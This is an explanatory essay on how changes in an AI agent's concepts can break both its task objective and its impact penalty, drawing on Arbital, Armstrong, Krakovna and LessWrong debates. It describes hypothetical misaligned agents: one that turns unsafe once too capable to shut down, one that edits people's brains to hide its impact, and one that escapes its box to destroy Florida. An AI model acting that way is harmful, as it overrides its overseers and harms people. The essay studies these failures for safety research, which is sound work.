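# Ontology shifts that break an AI agent's impact penalty and its task objective together

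## Task objectives, impact penalties and the world model they share

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score when its actions change its surroundings a great deal. AI safety researchers proposed it to limit the damage if the designer made a mistake in the main objective. But the objective and the penalty usually refer to the same kinds of things, such as vases, atoms or bank balances, and both rely on variables inside the agent that represent those things. A learning agent may reorganise its variables because it has found better physics or just a more convenient way to summarise its data. This is usually called an ontology shift. Afterwards, it is no longer obvious what the objective and the penalty refer to, and the problem may affect both at the same time. Researchers disagree about whether an ontology shift must damage both terms and about what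 would prevent that. Much of the debate took place in forum posts and comments between 2011 and 2022.

### An agent that plans with a model

The agent in these discussions has a world model, an internal description of its surroundings that it uses to predict the results of each available action. It also has a task objective, a reward or utility function that assigns a number to each predicted outcome. The agent uses the model to predict the outcome of each candidate plan, scores those outcomes with the objective, and carries out the plan with the highest score. The objective therefore evaluates only the model's description of the world.

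Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave a reason for building agents this way. Earlier theorists had defined utility over the agent's observations, and two of them, Orseau and Ring, had argued that many such agents would choose to use a "delusion box", a device that rewrites incoming observations to show the maximum reward. Hibbard proposed that the agent instead infer a model of the environment from its observations and actions, then compute utility from that model. He gave the example of his dogs, who are out of sight and, he believes, resting in the kitchen. His concern for their happiness is based on that belief rather than on currently seeing them.

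This remedy requires the designer to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function is about. In chess this does no harm, because the designer knows the whole environment and can program the model too. In the physical world the designer knows only that there are people, businesses and crops, not how the learned model will encode them. The utility function therefore starts as a set of specifications (a text description, some photographs, a table of numbers) that the agent must match to structures in its model. Hibbard concedes that the match may fail, in which case the agent fails too or keeps searching. He also says that in many real settings the agent should keep learning its model after it has begun to act on its mature utility function. The match therefore has to hold after every revision of the model.

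The model's format also doesn't have to resemble the world's. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a paper on safety designs for planning agents, notes that engineers typically invent custom data types for the states inside the model, to fit the relevant detail into limited storage. The resulting model may be almost a black box. The paper also allows for agents that use a pre-learned model and learn nothing further. Such an agent will never go through an ontology shift, but it will also never improve its model.

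### Adding a penalty

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals. In slightly simplified notation, the agent maximises

R(s) − λ · d(s, s′)

where s is the state that the agent brings about and R is the reward that the designer specified. The state s′ is the baseline, the state with which the agent's effects are compared. The deviation measure d says how far s lies from s′. The strength λ, a number of zero or more, sets how many points of reward one unit of deviation costs.

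Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained the idea on the podcast AXRP with the field's stock example, in which an agent has to cross a room and a vase stands on the shortest path. In a version with invented numbers, the direct path earns 10 and breaks the vase, for a deviation of 5. The detour earns 9 and scuffs the carpet, for a deviation of 0.5. Standing still earns nothing and changes nothing. With a penalty weight of λ, the direct path scores 10 − 5λ and the detour scores 9 − 0.5λ. If λ is below about 0.22, the agent takes the direct path and breaks the vase. Between 0.22 and 18, it takes the detour. Above 18, the penalty for scuffing the carpet exceeds the reward for the detour, so the agent stays where it is.

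The baseline s′ is hard to choose. Krakovna describes an environment in which sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. If s′ is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to take the sushi off the belt, because it was uneaten at the start. Most researchers therefore compare with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But then an agent whose task is to rescue a vase from the belt may collect its reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have smashed without it. A third option restarts the comparison at every step, so that s′ is the result of doing nothing from the previous state onwards. This removes the incentive to put the vase back, but it also removes the incentive to close the front door after opening it on the way to the shops. And in some jobs, such as Lindner and colleagues' example of a car on a highway, doing nothing is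 itself disastrous.

An inaction baseline has to come from the agent's world model, because once the agent has acted, nobody can observe the world in which it didn't. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists a prediction model as one of three things an agent needs to judge its own impact, along with a default world and a measure. An early forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, shows that the baseline also depends on the model's concepts. It imagines a master AI deciding whether to create a second one, and replaces the vague question "what if the second AI did not exist?" with a physical event. The second AI's source code travels down a wire, and a random event X either lets it through or erases it. The baseline is the world in which X erased the code. The post adds that the AI "needs a good ontology" and has to locate X in the world. If the model's concepts changed so much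 that it no longer contained a wire or an X, the AI could no longer define the baseline.

### Why a backstop

Lindner and colleagues explain why it is difficult to write an R good enough to make the penalty unnecessary. They divide what the designer wants into a part about the task and a part about the environment. The task part is relatively easy to specify, since the designer built the agent for that task and has thought about it. The environment part has to cover how the agent should treat everything else, including all the things it should leave alone, and no one can list those. (They relate this to the frame problem in classical AI, the difficulty of stating what an action does *not* change.) But people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes of any kind roughly approximates the environment part of the reward.

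Krakovna calls this "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated, but a general heuristic such as low impact might capture much of what people do *not* want, so that an agent which misses its designers' intentions at least avoids catastrophes such as turning everything into paperclips. She uses the reward function to specify what the agent should do and the impact measure to specify what it should not do. In *Safe impact measure*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) requires much more. A safe measure must capture every change to every variable that a human might care about, with no edge case in which a "low impact" action destroys a lot of value. It must also raise few enough false alarms that some plans still count as low impact.

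Early hopes for these penalties came partly from the idea that they could work without human values. Krakovna thinks this is probably impossible for a useful measure. A butterfly that alters next year's weather and an agent that steers a hurricane into a city both change the atmosphere enormously, and we can distinguish them only by what humans care about. She suggests that preferences can enter a penalty through the weights on different options, or through the representations designers use to define the measure. In the second case, the preferences depend on the choice of concepts, so a change of concepts can lose them even when every formula in the penalty stays the same.

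A backstop should work when the first line of defense has failed. An impact penalty that fails whenever R is wrong adds little.

### What the deviation measure can compare

The simplest impact measures use state variables. *Low impact*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, begins with the obvious idea of counting the variables that the agent causally affects. Naiff and Goel describe a more refined proposal, which lists billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and compares them with their baseline values. In one version, the penalty is based on the largest difference the agent expects in any single feature. The list has to be coarse enough to ignore the positions of individual atoms and fine enough that a catastrophe would change at least one feature.

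Designers can also define d over classes of objects, such as vases, animals and mountains. This fits how people usually talk about side effects, but an object's size is a bad guide to how much it matters. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI whose actions leave the Earth very slightly off balance. Over a billion years, the planets end up in noticeably different places. If d measures displaced mass, this is a far larger impact than killing every human.

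Other measures track changes in the agent's options. Krakovna's relative reachability measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, and averages the losses. In her test environment, an agent must push a box out of its way. The penalty is larger for pushing the box into a corner than against a wall, because a box against a wall can still slide along it. A box in a corner can never move again, so the agent can no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere. Attainable utility measures generalise this from reaching states to scoring well on a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are used only to detect change, not to direct the task. These measures refer to objects like vases less directly, or not at all, so they are examined more closely later. The agent must still use the same world model to estimate what it could reach or achieve.

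### What counts as an ontology shift

In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts or variables a world model uses to describe the world. An ontology shift is a change in that set, and it can happen in at least three ways.

A concept can split into several when a model improves. A simple model of gases has four variables: pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance. In that model, "one litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" describes a single situation. A better model, based on the van der Waals equation, also includes the volume of the molecules themselves, which varies between substances. The same description now covers several situations, such as a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen. An objective that mentions only "gas" fits all of them equally well and doesn't specify whether the differences between them matter.

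One concept can also replace another. When physicists describe matter in terms of quarks or quantum fields, atoms are no longer among the theory's basic objects. They can still be recovered as patterns in the new objects, but a person or procedure has to do this. A function that looks up "atom" in the list of basic objects returns nothing.

Finally, the model can gain a new abstraction without any discovery about what the world consists of. Lindner and colleagues mention an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop, where modelling each potential customer separately would be counterproductive when broader aggregates suffice. If such an agent started with individual customers and later found that a few market segments predicted sales just as well, it might do most of its planning in segments from then on. A penalty that the designers had written over individual customers would then refer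 to a part of the model that the agent hardly uses. Lindner and colleagues warn more generally that more advanced systems may benefit from changing their own features to predict better, and that designers would then lose control over how fine-grained those features are.

### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration is an agent whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes it at length. Diamond is a deliberately easy target. Unlike happiness or fairness, it has a definition that looks exact: the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent also has unlimited computing power, so a lack of computation can't explain any failure.

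The designers may still not know what carbon atoms ultimately are, or they may know and be unable to find carbon atoms inside the agent's model. The second problem alone prevents them from giving AIXI a goal about diamonds. AIXI is a mathematical idealisation of an agent that considers all computable explanations of its sensory input. Each explanation is an arbitrary program that predicts the next bits from, say, a webcam. Even if one of those programs contained a perfect atom-by-atom simulation of the room, there would be no general rule for counting the diamonds in it.

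Arbital therefore restricts the agent to hypotheses made of classical atoms, to give the definition its best chance of working. In this version, called AIXI-atomic, every possible universe is a list of atoms. Each carbon atom has the label 6 and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. This is about as precise as an objective can be, and it works perfectly within the model.

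The agent then runs in our universe, which does not consist of classical atoms, and experiments start to produce nuclear and quantum results. A chemist who liked diamonds would decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and carry on. AIXI-atomic cannot do that, because it has no hypotheses about nuclei. The simplest atomic hypothesis that fits its data is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then chooses actions to maximise the expected amount of diamond in the universe outside that imaginary computer. Arbital says that it is not obvious what the agent would do, which seems right, but it probably would not make diamonds.

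AIXI-atomic fails even when its predictions of its webcam are excellent, because it has no way to carry the label 6 over to the things the label was meant to pick out. Arbital calls this task utility rebinding and says that no candidate formula for it exists, although Peter de Blanc proposed a procedure for translating a utility function from one model into another.

Suppose that an agent *can* form hypotheses about nuclei and that its designers can rebind "carbon" to nuclei with six protons. Some of those nuclei have six neutrons and some, carbon-14, have eight. Carbon-14 is heavier but forms the same kinds of bonds, and the old definition doesn't settle whether a crystal of it counts as diamond. The designers had no concept of a neutron when they wrote the objective, so they cannot have intended either answer. Arbital compares this with the question of whether chimpanzees are persons, once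 one thinks of a person as an arrangement of mental capacities, some of which chimpanzees have. More physics will not answer such questions, because they call for a decision about what to value.

The example relies heavily on a revolution in physics, but the same problem could arise in the ordinary course of learning. Arbital gives two replies to the reasonable objection that today's physics is good enough for any agent people are likely to build. The first is that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, which is a short record to base a safety argument on. The second, which is stronger, is that a realistic agent would not model the world atom by atom. It would use something like a multi-level map, with wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revised fundamental physics.

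The diamond example concerns the task objective, but impact penalties must meet the same requirement. Arbital's *low impact* entry describes the need for a single impact metric that behaves as intended if the universe turns out to consist of quantum fields, and that also applies while the agent is still thinking in chess moves or voxels (small cubes of space). The entry describes this as already "sounding pretty nontrivial".

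### New beliefs, new inputs and new concepts

Most revisions to an agent's world model are not ontology shifts. If an agent hears a crash and lowers its probability that a vase is intact, it has changed a belief but not its concept of a vase, so the objective and the penalty can both use the new probability as they used the old one.

Unfamiliar inputs are easier to confuse with an ontology shift. For example, a classifier that labels colour pictures "cat" or "dog" may be trained only on black cats and white dogs, so it learns to go by colour and labels a white cat "dog". It fails badly because the picture is unlike its training data, but it still uses the same pixels, labels and rule. In an ontology shift, the learning system changes the world model itself, which can happen even when the agent is in a familiar room.

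The difference between strange inputs and revised concepts matters most for prevention. Engineers can guard against strange inputs by controlling the agent's environment or adding a detector that reacts when inputs stop resembling the training data. Neither measure does much about a system that revises its own concepts in familiar surroundings. To make dangerous revisions less likely, engineers would have to change the learning system itself. Once something has gone wrong, the options look much the same in both cases, including switching the agent off. Stuart Armstrong, whose term "model splintering" covers features that are valid in one model and break down in the next, links the two problems more closely. His view has some merit, since strange inputs often prompt a revision. For example, an agent that sorts animals by colour has good reason to stop if it keeps encountering white cats.

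All this assumes that we can tell when a model's concepts have changed, but for real systems the answer depends partly on how we describe them. In most neural networks the formal variables never change, because engineers fix the units and connections at the start and training adjusts only the connection strengths. Similarly, when AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics, it only shifts probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation. Systems that add nodes or build a causal graph as they learn change their variables more visibly. With some ingenuity, though, we can describe these as fixed systems too, by starting with enough variables and treating each later change as a change in the probabilities.

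Suppose engineers retrain the cat classifier on animals of every colour. The network has the same units as before and only its weights have changed, but those units may now encode the shape of an ear where they used to encode only black and white. Anyone who had attached a reward or a penalty to the old colour signal would have good reason to call that a new ontology. Whether a trained network has gone through an ontology shift depends on what its units represent together, which a list of its variables doesn't show. People who interpret the same units differently may therefore disagree about whether a shift has occurred.

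## The view that a change of concepts breaks both together

Peter de Blanc described the problem for objectives in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) and named it an ontological crisis. An agent's goal may not be well defined in its new ontology, and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan towards its goals. The reasoning doesn't depend on the function being a goal, so it applies equally to an impact penalty.

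The view that one change breaks both terms combines two arguments. The diamond maximiser shows how an objective can lose its meaning. The strongest argument that the penalty can fail is in Arbital's entry on low impact, which describes several ways a penalty can stop working as the agent's model improves. The entry doesn't discuss what happens to the task objective at the same time, so the joint failure is a short inference from the two arguments.

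### How a penalty stops working

Suppose designers define impact as the total expected movement of all atoms, compared with where those atoms would be if the agent did nothing. This measure correctly penalises an explosion more than a walk across the room. But Arbital's entry points out that it returns 0 as soon as the agent concludes that there are no atoms, only quarks. The function adds up how far each atom in the agent's model has moved, and if the model contains no atoms, the sum is zero whatever the agent does.

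A programmer could catch the simplest version of this failure by making the function halt the agent whenever the list is empty. But the check would miss a model that still has a category called "atom" and now uses it for only a small part of all matter. The function would then return a small, ordinary-looking number.

A penalty can also fail by reaching its maximum. Take the simplest proposal, which counts the variables that the agent causally affects. In a crude model of a room, opening a door might affect the door and the draught, and nothing in the next town. Real physics has no such gaps. When you twitch your thumb, the gravitational ripples from its moving atoms spread out and eventually exert infinitesimal forces on atoms at the other side of the galaxy. Once the agent models this, every action affects every particle in its future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal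 from the agent could reach. If that region contains K variables, then every plan scores

R − λK

and subtracting the same number from every plan leaves their order unchanged. A larger λ doesn't help, because it also lowers all the scores equally. The agent behaves as if it had no penalty.

Quantum mechanics can lead to the same result. Physicists can describe the world as a point, or a spread of points, in configuration space, the space of all possible arrangements of everything. Each of the agent's actions leads to a different part of that space, so a measure that checks only whether two outcomes lie in separate parts gives its maximum value every time. The natural fix is to measure the size of each effect instead of counting effects, but in chaotic systems such as the weather, even tiny effects grow large.

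Arbital's entry also describes a penalty that somebody once wrote as a fraction, X/Y, where Y could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. An agent with this penalty would spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous impacts. So a faulty penalty can override the task objective, and it might do so only once the agent becomes able to imagine such universes.

The obvious remedy is a measure of distance that works in any model. In slightly simplified notation, the entry's version is

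penalty(π) = E[ ‖(o | π₀) − (o | π)‖ ]

where π is the policy under evaluation, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, o is the outcome and the double bars stand for the distance between two outcomes. E is the average over the agent's uncertainty. This formula looks neutral about concepts, but the distance has to exist for every model that the agent might ever adopt, and a given number has to stand for roughly the same amount of disturbance in each. The entry assumes such a distance for the sake of argument and doesn't construct one.

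Even then, a new concept could cause trouble. In one of the entry's examples, an agent that is supposed to cure cancer with minimal impact has a model that includes the global death rate. It cures cancer, then takes other actions to keep the annual death statistics where they were. An agent that modeled individual patients but no death rate would have no such number to restore. The penalty still works as written, but adding one summary variable to the agent's model makes it dangerous.

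### Safe in training, unsafe later

Arbital's entry uses the term "treacherous context change" for a change of circumstances that turns an apparently safe agent into an unsafe one. An agent penalised for the number of variables it affects might begin training with a small causal model in which most actions affect only a few things. The penalty would favour plans with fewer effects, the agent would choose them, and its engineers would see exactly the behaviour they wanted. If the agent then became more capable and adopted a causal model in which every action affects everything, the penalty would be the same for all plans. By then the agent might be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

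This can happen without the agent deceiving anybody. It may have followed the same formula throughout, and the tests during training may have been thorough and honestly run. But those tests covered the formula combined with the old model and gave little information about the formula combined with the new one, so more tests of the same kind would increase confidence in the agent without making it much safer.

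The timing is worrying because the growth in ability that leads the agent to a better model of physics also makes it harder to stop. A more intelligent agent can also foresee more of its effects, take seriously a larger number of improbable disasters, and offset an impact in new ways, such as editing people's brains so that they don't notice it. A list of forbidden changes is especially vulnerable, because the people who wrote it will not have included things that the agent could not affect at the time.

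Keeping a human in the loop doesn't help much either if that human relies on the same measure. Arbital's entry suggests a modest fallback in which the impact measure, instead of restraining the agent directly, ranks a plan's expected effects by size so that operators can ask about the large ones. The ranking stops being useful once the atom-based measure has dropped to zero, which leaves no large effects to ask about, or the counting measure has reached its maximum, which makes all effects tie.

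None of this shows that the failure would come late. The entry says that the critical threshold might come after the agent was too intelligent to shut down, but an agent could equally well learn about quarks from a textbook in its first week of training. Engineers would then see the penalty fail while they could still do something about it. The argument also holds only if the penalty always applies to whatever variables the model currently uses. An agent can know that its actions disturb distant particles while its penalty is still defined in terms of vases.

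### Why the combination matters

An invented example shows why it matters whether the objective fails along with the penalty. An agent has to remove the dust from a bakery's storeroom and can choose between three plans. It can do nothing, for a reward of 0. It can vacuum carefully around the sacks of flour, for a reward of 10. Or it can recklessly hose out the whole room, washing the flour down the drain, for a reward of 8, because some wet dust stays in the corners. The penalty, which depends on how much flour the agent disturbs, is 0 for doing nothing, 1 for the careful plan and 20 for the reckless one, and λ is 1.

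The agent then learns that dust and flour behave alike in air and water, and it begins to represent both as "fine powder". The objective now attaches to fine powder, so the reckless plan earns 15, because washing away the flour counts as a success. The penalty function looks for an entry called "flour", finds nothing, and returns 0 for every plan. A single merger of two concepts has damaged both terms. (If the penalty had attached to fine powder as well, the agent would have earned a reward and paid a penalty for removing the same stuff, and the result would have depended on the numbers.)

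| State of the two terms | Do nothing | Careful plan | Reckless plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0 | 9 | −12 | Careful |
| Only the objective broken | 0 | 9 | −5 | Careful |
| Only the penalty broken | 0 | 10 | 8 | Careful |
| Both broken | 0 | 10 | 15 | Reckless |

The agent prefers the reckless plan only in the last row, where both the objective and the penalty are broken. If only the objective is broken, the penalty still works as a backstop and keeps the agent from choosing the reckless plan. If only the penalty is broken, the agent has no reason to prefer the reckless plan, because that plan is worse at removing dust.

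These results depend on the chosen numbers. With the penalty intact, the agent picks the reckless plan only if the mistaken reward for it exceeds 29, which is enough to outweigh the deduction of 20. Without the penalty, a reward just over 10 is enough, so between 10 and 29 the flour is safe only if the penalty still works. The agent can also do damage with its objective intact. In the earlier vase example, the direct path earned more than the detour from the start, so the agent would break the vase as soon as the penalty disappeared.

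Comparing only three plans also understates the danger, because a capable agent compares a very large number of plans and carries out the one with the highest score. If a change of concepts has introduced errors into both terms, the highest-scoring plans will tend to be those with an overstated reward and an understated penalty. Arbital's entry describes a similar pressure on any imperfect penalty: the more the penalty restricts the agent, the more the agent gains by finding a loophole in the penalty's definition. Errors that look small and random across all plans can therefore be large in the plan that the agent picks.

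The effect of a penalty at its maximum depends on whether it also applies to doing nothing. Suppose both of the storeroom agent's terms are broken, but the penalty comes out as 100 for all three plans instead of 0. The scores are −100 for doing nothing, −90 for the careful plan and −85 for the reckless plan, so the reckless plan wins, as it did when the penalty was 0. If the penalty is 100 for everything except doing nothing, the scores are 0, −90 and −85, and the agent does nothing.

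Which of these happens depends on the baseline. If the measure compares the outcome with the result of doing nothing, then doing nothing gets no penalty, because its distance from the baseline is zero. If the measure counts effects on particles, even an idle agent gets the full penalty, because its transistors move electrons while it decides what to do. The same is true if the baseline is a world in which the agent never existed, because running the agent makes the world differ from that baseline even if the agent decides to do nothing.

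Paralysis is much better than the other outcome, but it may not last. An engineer who finds the agent idle might well conclude that λ is too high and lower it. Once λ drops below 0.15, the agent starts to act again and hoses out the storeroom. No value of λ makes the agent choose the careful plan, because both plans now incur the same penalty and the reckless one has the higher reward.

### Relative reachability with finer states

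It is easy to see how a change of concepts could break impact measures based on atoms or on counting variables. Relative reachability seems less vulnerable, because its formula mentions no particular kind of object. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) designed it to work without predefined features of the environment, and partly to fix a saturation problem in an earlier measure.

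That earlier measure, unreachability, is based on how hard it has become to return to the baseline. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is, in the version without discounting, the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from x to y. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ the baseline. Any irreversible action brings the penalty to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases incurs no larger penalty than breaking one. In the test environment with the box, pushing the box in either direction is irreversible, and the penalty did not steer the agent away from the corner with any baseline that Krakovna and colleagues tried.

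Relative reachability replaces the single comparison with an average over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum is over all x in S. Gains in reachability count as zero.

The formula still needs a set of states S, which comes from the agent's model. Krakovna and colleagues used small gridworlds in which S was fixed, so their experiments don't show what happens when S changes. We can work that out from the definition with another invented example.

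The penalty works as intended in a room with a chair, which can stand on the left or the right, and a vase, which is either whole or broken. The room has four possible states, and the agent can reach all of them from the baseline, where the chair is on the left and the vase is whole. If the agent moves the chair, it can move it back, so it can still reach all four states and the penalty is 0. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5.

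The model now includes one more variable, whether the floor is scuffed, and moving the chair scuffs it permanently. From the baseline, the agent can reach six of the eight states, because it can't get the chair to the right without scuffing the floor. Moving the chair rules out the two states with a clean floor, for a penalty of 2/8, or 0.25. Breaking the vase rules out three states, for a penalty of 0.375. Without the scuff variable, the penalties were 0 for moving the chair and 0.5 for breaking the vase.

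In the extreme case, a state specifies the position of every molecule in the room. Suppose there are a billion such states and the agent could reach a thousand of them from the baseline, though the true numbers would be vastly larger. Moving the chair scrapes the floor and stirs the air, and putting it back doesn't return the molecules to their places. Afterwards the agent can reach a different thousand states, practically none of which were among the original thousand. It has lost about a thousand states out of a billion, so the penalty is about one millionth. If the agent breaks the vase, it also loses about a thousand states, so the penalty is about the same.

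This reproduces both of the failures described earlier. The agent can't lose more than it could have reached, so the highest possible penalty is now about one millionth, which is negligible under a λ chosen for penalties of 0.5. If engineers rescale the measure so that its maximum is 1, moving a chair and breaking a vase both get a penalty of about 1, while doing nothing gets 0. With a baseline that restarts at every step, each action would get about the same penalty, which favours plans with few actions. In the box environment, the shortest route pushes the box into the corner.

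The extreme case is unrealistic because no real agent could plan with a complete list of molecular states. In the more realistic case of the scuffed floor, the penalty becomes less discriminating without failing completely. But even a measure that names no objects depends on how finely the model divides the world, which a change of concepts can alter.

### How badly the objective can break

The danger of losing the penalty depends on how the objective fails. The loss does little harm if the objective no longer favours any plan. In the storeroom example, suppose the objective also searched for a missing concept and returned 0 for every plan. All three plans would then score 0, and the agent's goals would not favour the reckless one.

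*Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, lists an informal typology of such crises that Armstrong posted in October 2011. His example is an agent that believes in Newtonian physics and must maximise pleasure over time. The agent then discovers relativity, in which the time that passes for people depends on how they move. Depending on how its goal carries over, it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid everyone to move.

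Armstrong distinguishes five degrees of crisis. In the first, the agent no longer understands the world at all. He considers this harmless but very unlikely, since the agent's own observations and reasoning produced the new model. In the second, the agent understands the world, but its utility function is scrambled and depends on things the agent can't influence, such as microscopic details of a chaotic system. He expects that agent to become catatonic and rates the danger as low. In the third, the utility function is scrambled but the agent can still influence it. He rates this danger as very high, although the goals may be so bizarre that people notice. He rates the fourth degree worst because the utility function resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, which makes the change hard to spot. In the fifth, there is only a little noise. He still rates the danger as high, but thinks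 precautions built into the utility function may still partly work.

His examples of precautions are value learning and utility indifference. Utility indifference, which he proposed in 2010, adjusts an agent's utility function so that the agent doesn't care whether a certain explosive charge goes off and has no reason to disarm it. He doesn't mention impact penalties, but his remark should apply to them too, because they are also precautions inside the function that the crisis disturbs. In the storeroom example, if the reckless plan earns its mistaken 15 and the penalty keeps a fraction k of its strength on every plan, the careful plan scores 10 − k and the reckless plan 15 − 20k. The careful plan wins as long as k is above roughly 0.26, so the penalty could lose most of its strength and still protect the flour. A joint failure is therefore most alarming when both terms break completely,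 and Armstrong's typology gives no reason to think that they usually would.

The comments under the typology challenge it in several ways. The first reply is about the kind of agent Armstrong has in mind, whose designers write its prior (its starting probabilities for all the hypotheses it can consider) and its utility function in the same ontology. The commenter argued that such an agent can never abandon that ontology. It will either become more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, use the old concepts to model its new observations. De Blanc's agents, by contrast, explicitly move from one ontology to another.

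If the commenter is right, an atom-based penalty in such an agent would never drop to zero, because the agent would never stop believing in atoms. But the penalty could still fail to measure the agent's effects on our world. Suppose that AIXI-atomic, the diamond maximiser with the imaginary computer, also had a penalty on atom movements. It would believe that dusting a shelf and flattening a city both rewrite some of the computer's memory, and that the atoms involved are those of the memory. The objective and the penalty would both remain well defined, so a programmer checking for missing concepts would find nothing wrong, even though neither term would be about our world any more.

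Other comments address Armstrong's two comforting cases. The first commenter doubted that an agent with goals that are very hard to influence would be catatonic. It might gather resources to find out whether it could influence them after all, or act for the sake of unlikely worlds in which influence is easier. Another commenter imagined an agent that cares only about moving one speck of dust by a micrometre on a distant planet, and only if that planet meets a very improbable condition. This agent would still take over the universe in case the speck exists. A reply narrowed the claim to goals that are impossible, rather than very hard, to influence. But an agent that assigns no event a probability of exactly zero would hardly ever treat anything as impossible.

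A separate objection was that the word "catatonic" suggests a confused human being, whereas software with incoherent goals has undefined behaviour that depends on how it was built. The commenter's example was a memory manager, a subsystem that does a little planning to keep the agent's memory in order. While the agent's overall goals are coherent, they limit what this subsystem does. Once those goals no longer favour any action over another, the memory manager may be the only part still directing the agent, which then becomes a competent optimiser of memory. Designers who want a quiet shutdown would have to specify it in advance, in a way that doesn't lead the agent to make the whole universe quiet. The same problem applies to the storeroom agent whose plans all score 0. Something has to break the tie, and the bakery can't count on the agent doing nothing.

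The first reply also disputed the discussion's premise. The commenter thought it quite unlikely that people would build an advanced agent by writing a prior and a utility function in the same ontology. In more realistic designs, the commenter argued, the agent would have to extend its values to new situations long before any ontological crisis, and if that went well, it was overwhelmingly likely to keep going well. The first part of this objection is strong, because the clearest failures, the empty list and the count of every particle, do need a formula that someone wrote over named variables. The commenter only asserted the second part, and the storeroom agent counts against it, because that agent handled flour and dust correctly every day until it found a more compact way to represent them.

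## The view that the penalty should rest on fixed variables

The storeroom penalty returned zero because the agent had reorganised its model and no longer had a variable called "flour". A natural response is to attach the penalty to quantities that every later version of the model must keep, and let the agent revise everything else. The fixed quantities could be coarse facts about the world, such as the closing numbers of a stock exchange, or the readings of the agent's own sensors. They could also be the agent's original concepts, which it would keep using only to score its plans.

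### A penalty on coarse facts

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give a formal definition of a penalty on coarse facts. Their agent maximises

U = u − μR

where u is the task utility, R is the penalty and μ is its weight, the λ of the earlier examples. They put an upper bound on u and want the agent to get close to it without much difficulty, so that drastic plans gain very little. The baseline works as in Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed* (2012), the forum post with the wire, except that the random event now decides whether the agent itself is switched on. X is the event that it is, and ¬X the event that it isn't.

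The agent can't simply compare the probability of each complete world given X and given ¬X. A complete description of a world includes whether the agent is running in it, so one of the two probabilities is always zero. Armstrong and Levinstein, whose proposal is the one with billions of features that Naiff and Goel describe, therefore compare only the values of those variables. They write V_w for the values in world w, and treat two worlds with the same values as equivalent. The penalty is

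R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

where P is the agent's own probability. Suppose the list had one entry, whether the Shanghai stock exchange closes higher tomorrow. If the agent put the probability of a rise at 0.50 without itself and 0.53 with itself, R would be 0.03.

The formula works less well with a long list of variables. Suppose the list has twenty independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. Every combination of answers then has a probability of about one in a million. If an agent makes one fact certain, it doubles the probability of half the combinations and rules out the other half. The penalty is the largest change in any combination's probability, which here is only about one in a million. Armstrong and Levinstein want extra variables to constrain the agent more tightly, but here each one halves the penalty. The 2012 post instead adds up the differences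 over all combinations, which gives 1 in this example however long the list is. That seems the better choice, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their maximum.

Such a penalty might survive a change of concepts because its variables don't need exact definitions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest defining the stock exchange's closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but the agent would then compare noise with noise. Armstrong made a similar point about iron in the atmosphere in the comments under his post. Even if iron isn't quite what we thought, the variable still works as long as it measures something there that a misbehaving AI would disturb.

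Unlike the penalty, a task objective cannot tolerate drift in the definitions of its variables. An agent that must produce as much iron as possible will produce the wrong thing if its definition of iron drifts. The penalty only compares two predictions about the same quantity, even if that quantity is no longer iron, and a modest drift affects both predictions. If Armstrong is right, an ontology shift could ruin the objective and leave the penalty mostly intact.

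In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a follow-up to the 2012 post about a year later, Armstrong favoured a different approach over the post's coarse-graining idea. It compares how informative X is with how informative the agent's other evidence is. But this comparison relies on the averages the agent uses to summarise the world, such as temperature and pressure, so a change in the agent's concepts would directly alter the penalty.

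### The dispute about butterfly effects

A list of fixed variables is no use if every action disturbs all of them. Yudkowsky raised this problem in the comments under Armstrong's 2012 post. He argued that even the firing of transistors has effects that keep growing, so the agent would end up deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel them and return the world to the path it would have taken without the agent. In his example, you ask an AI that only answers questions whether a certain program ever halts, and it answers yes. Seeing the answer makes you sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

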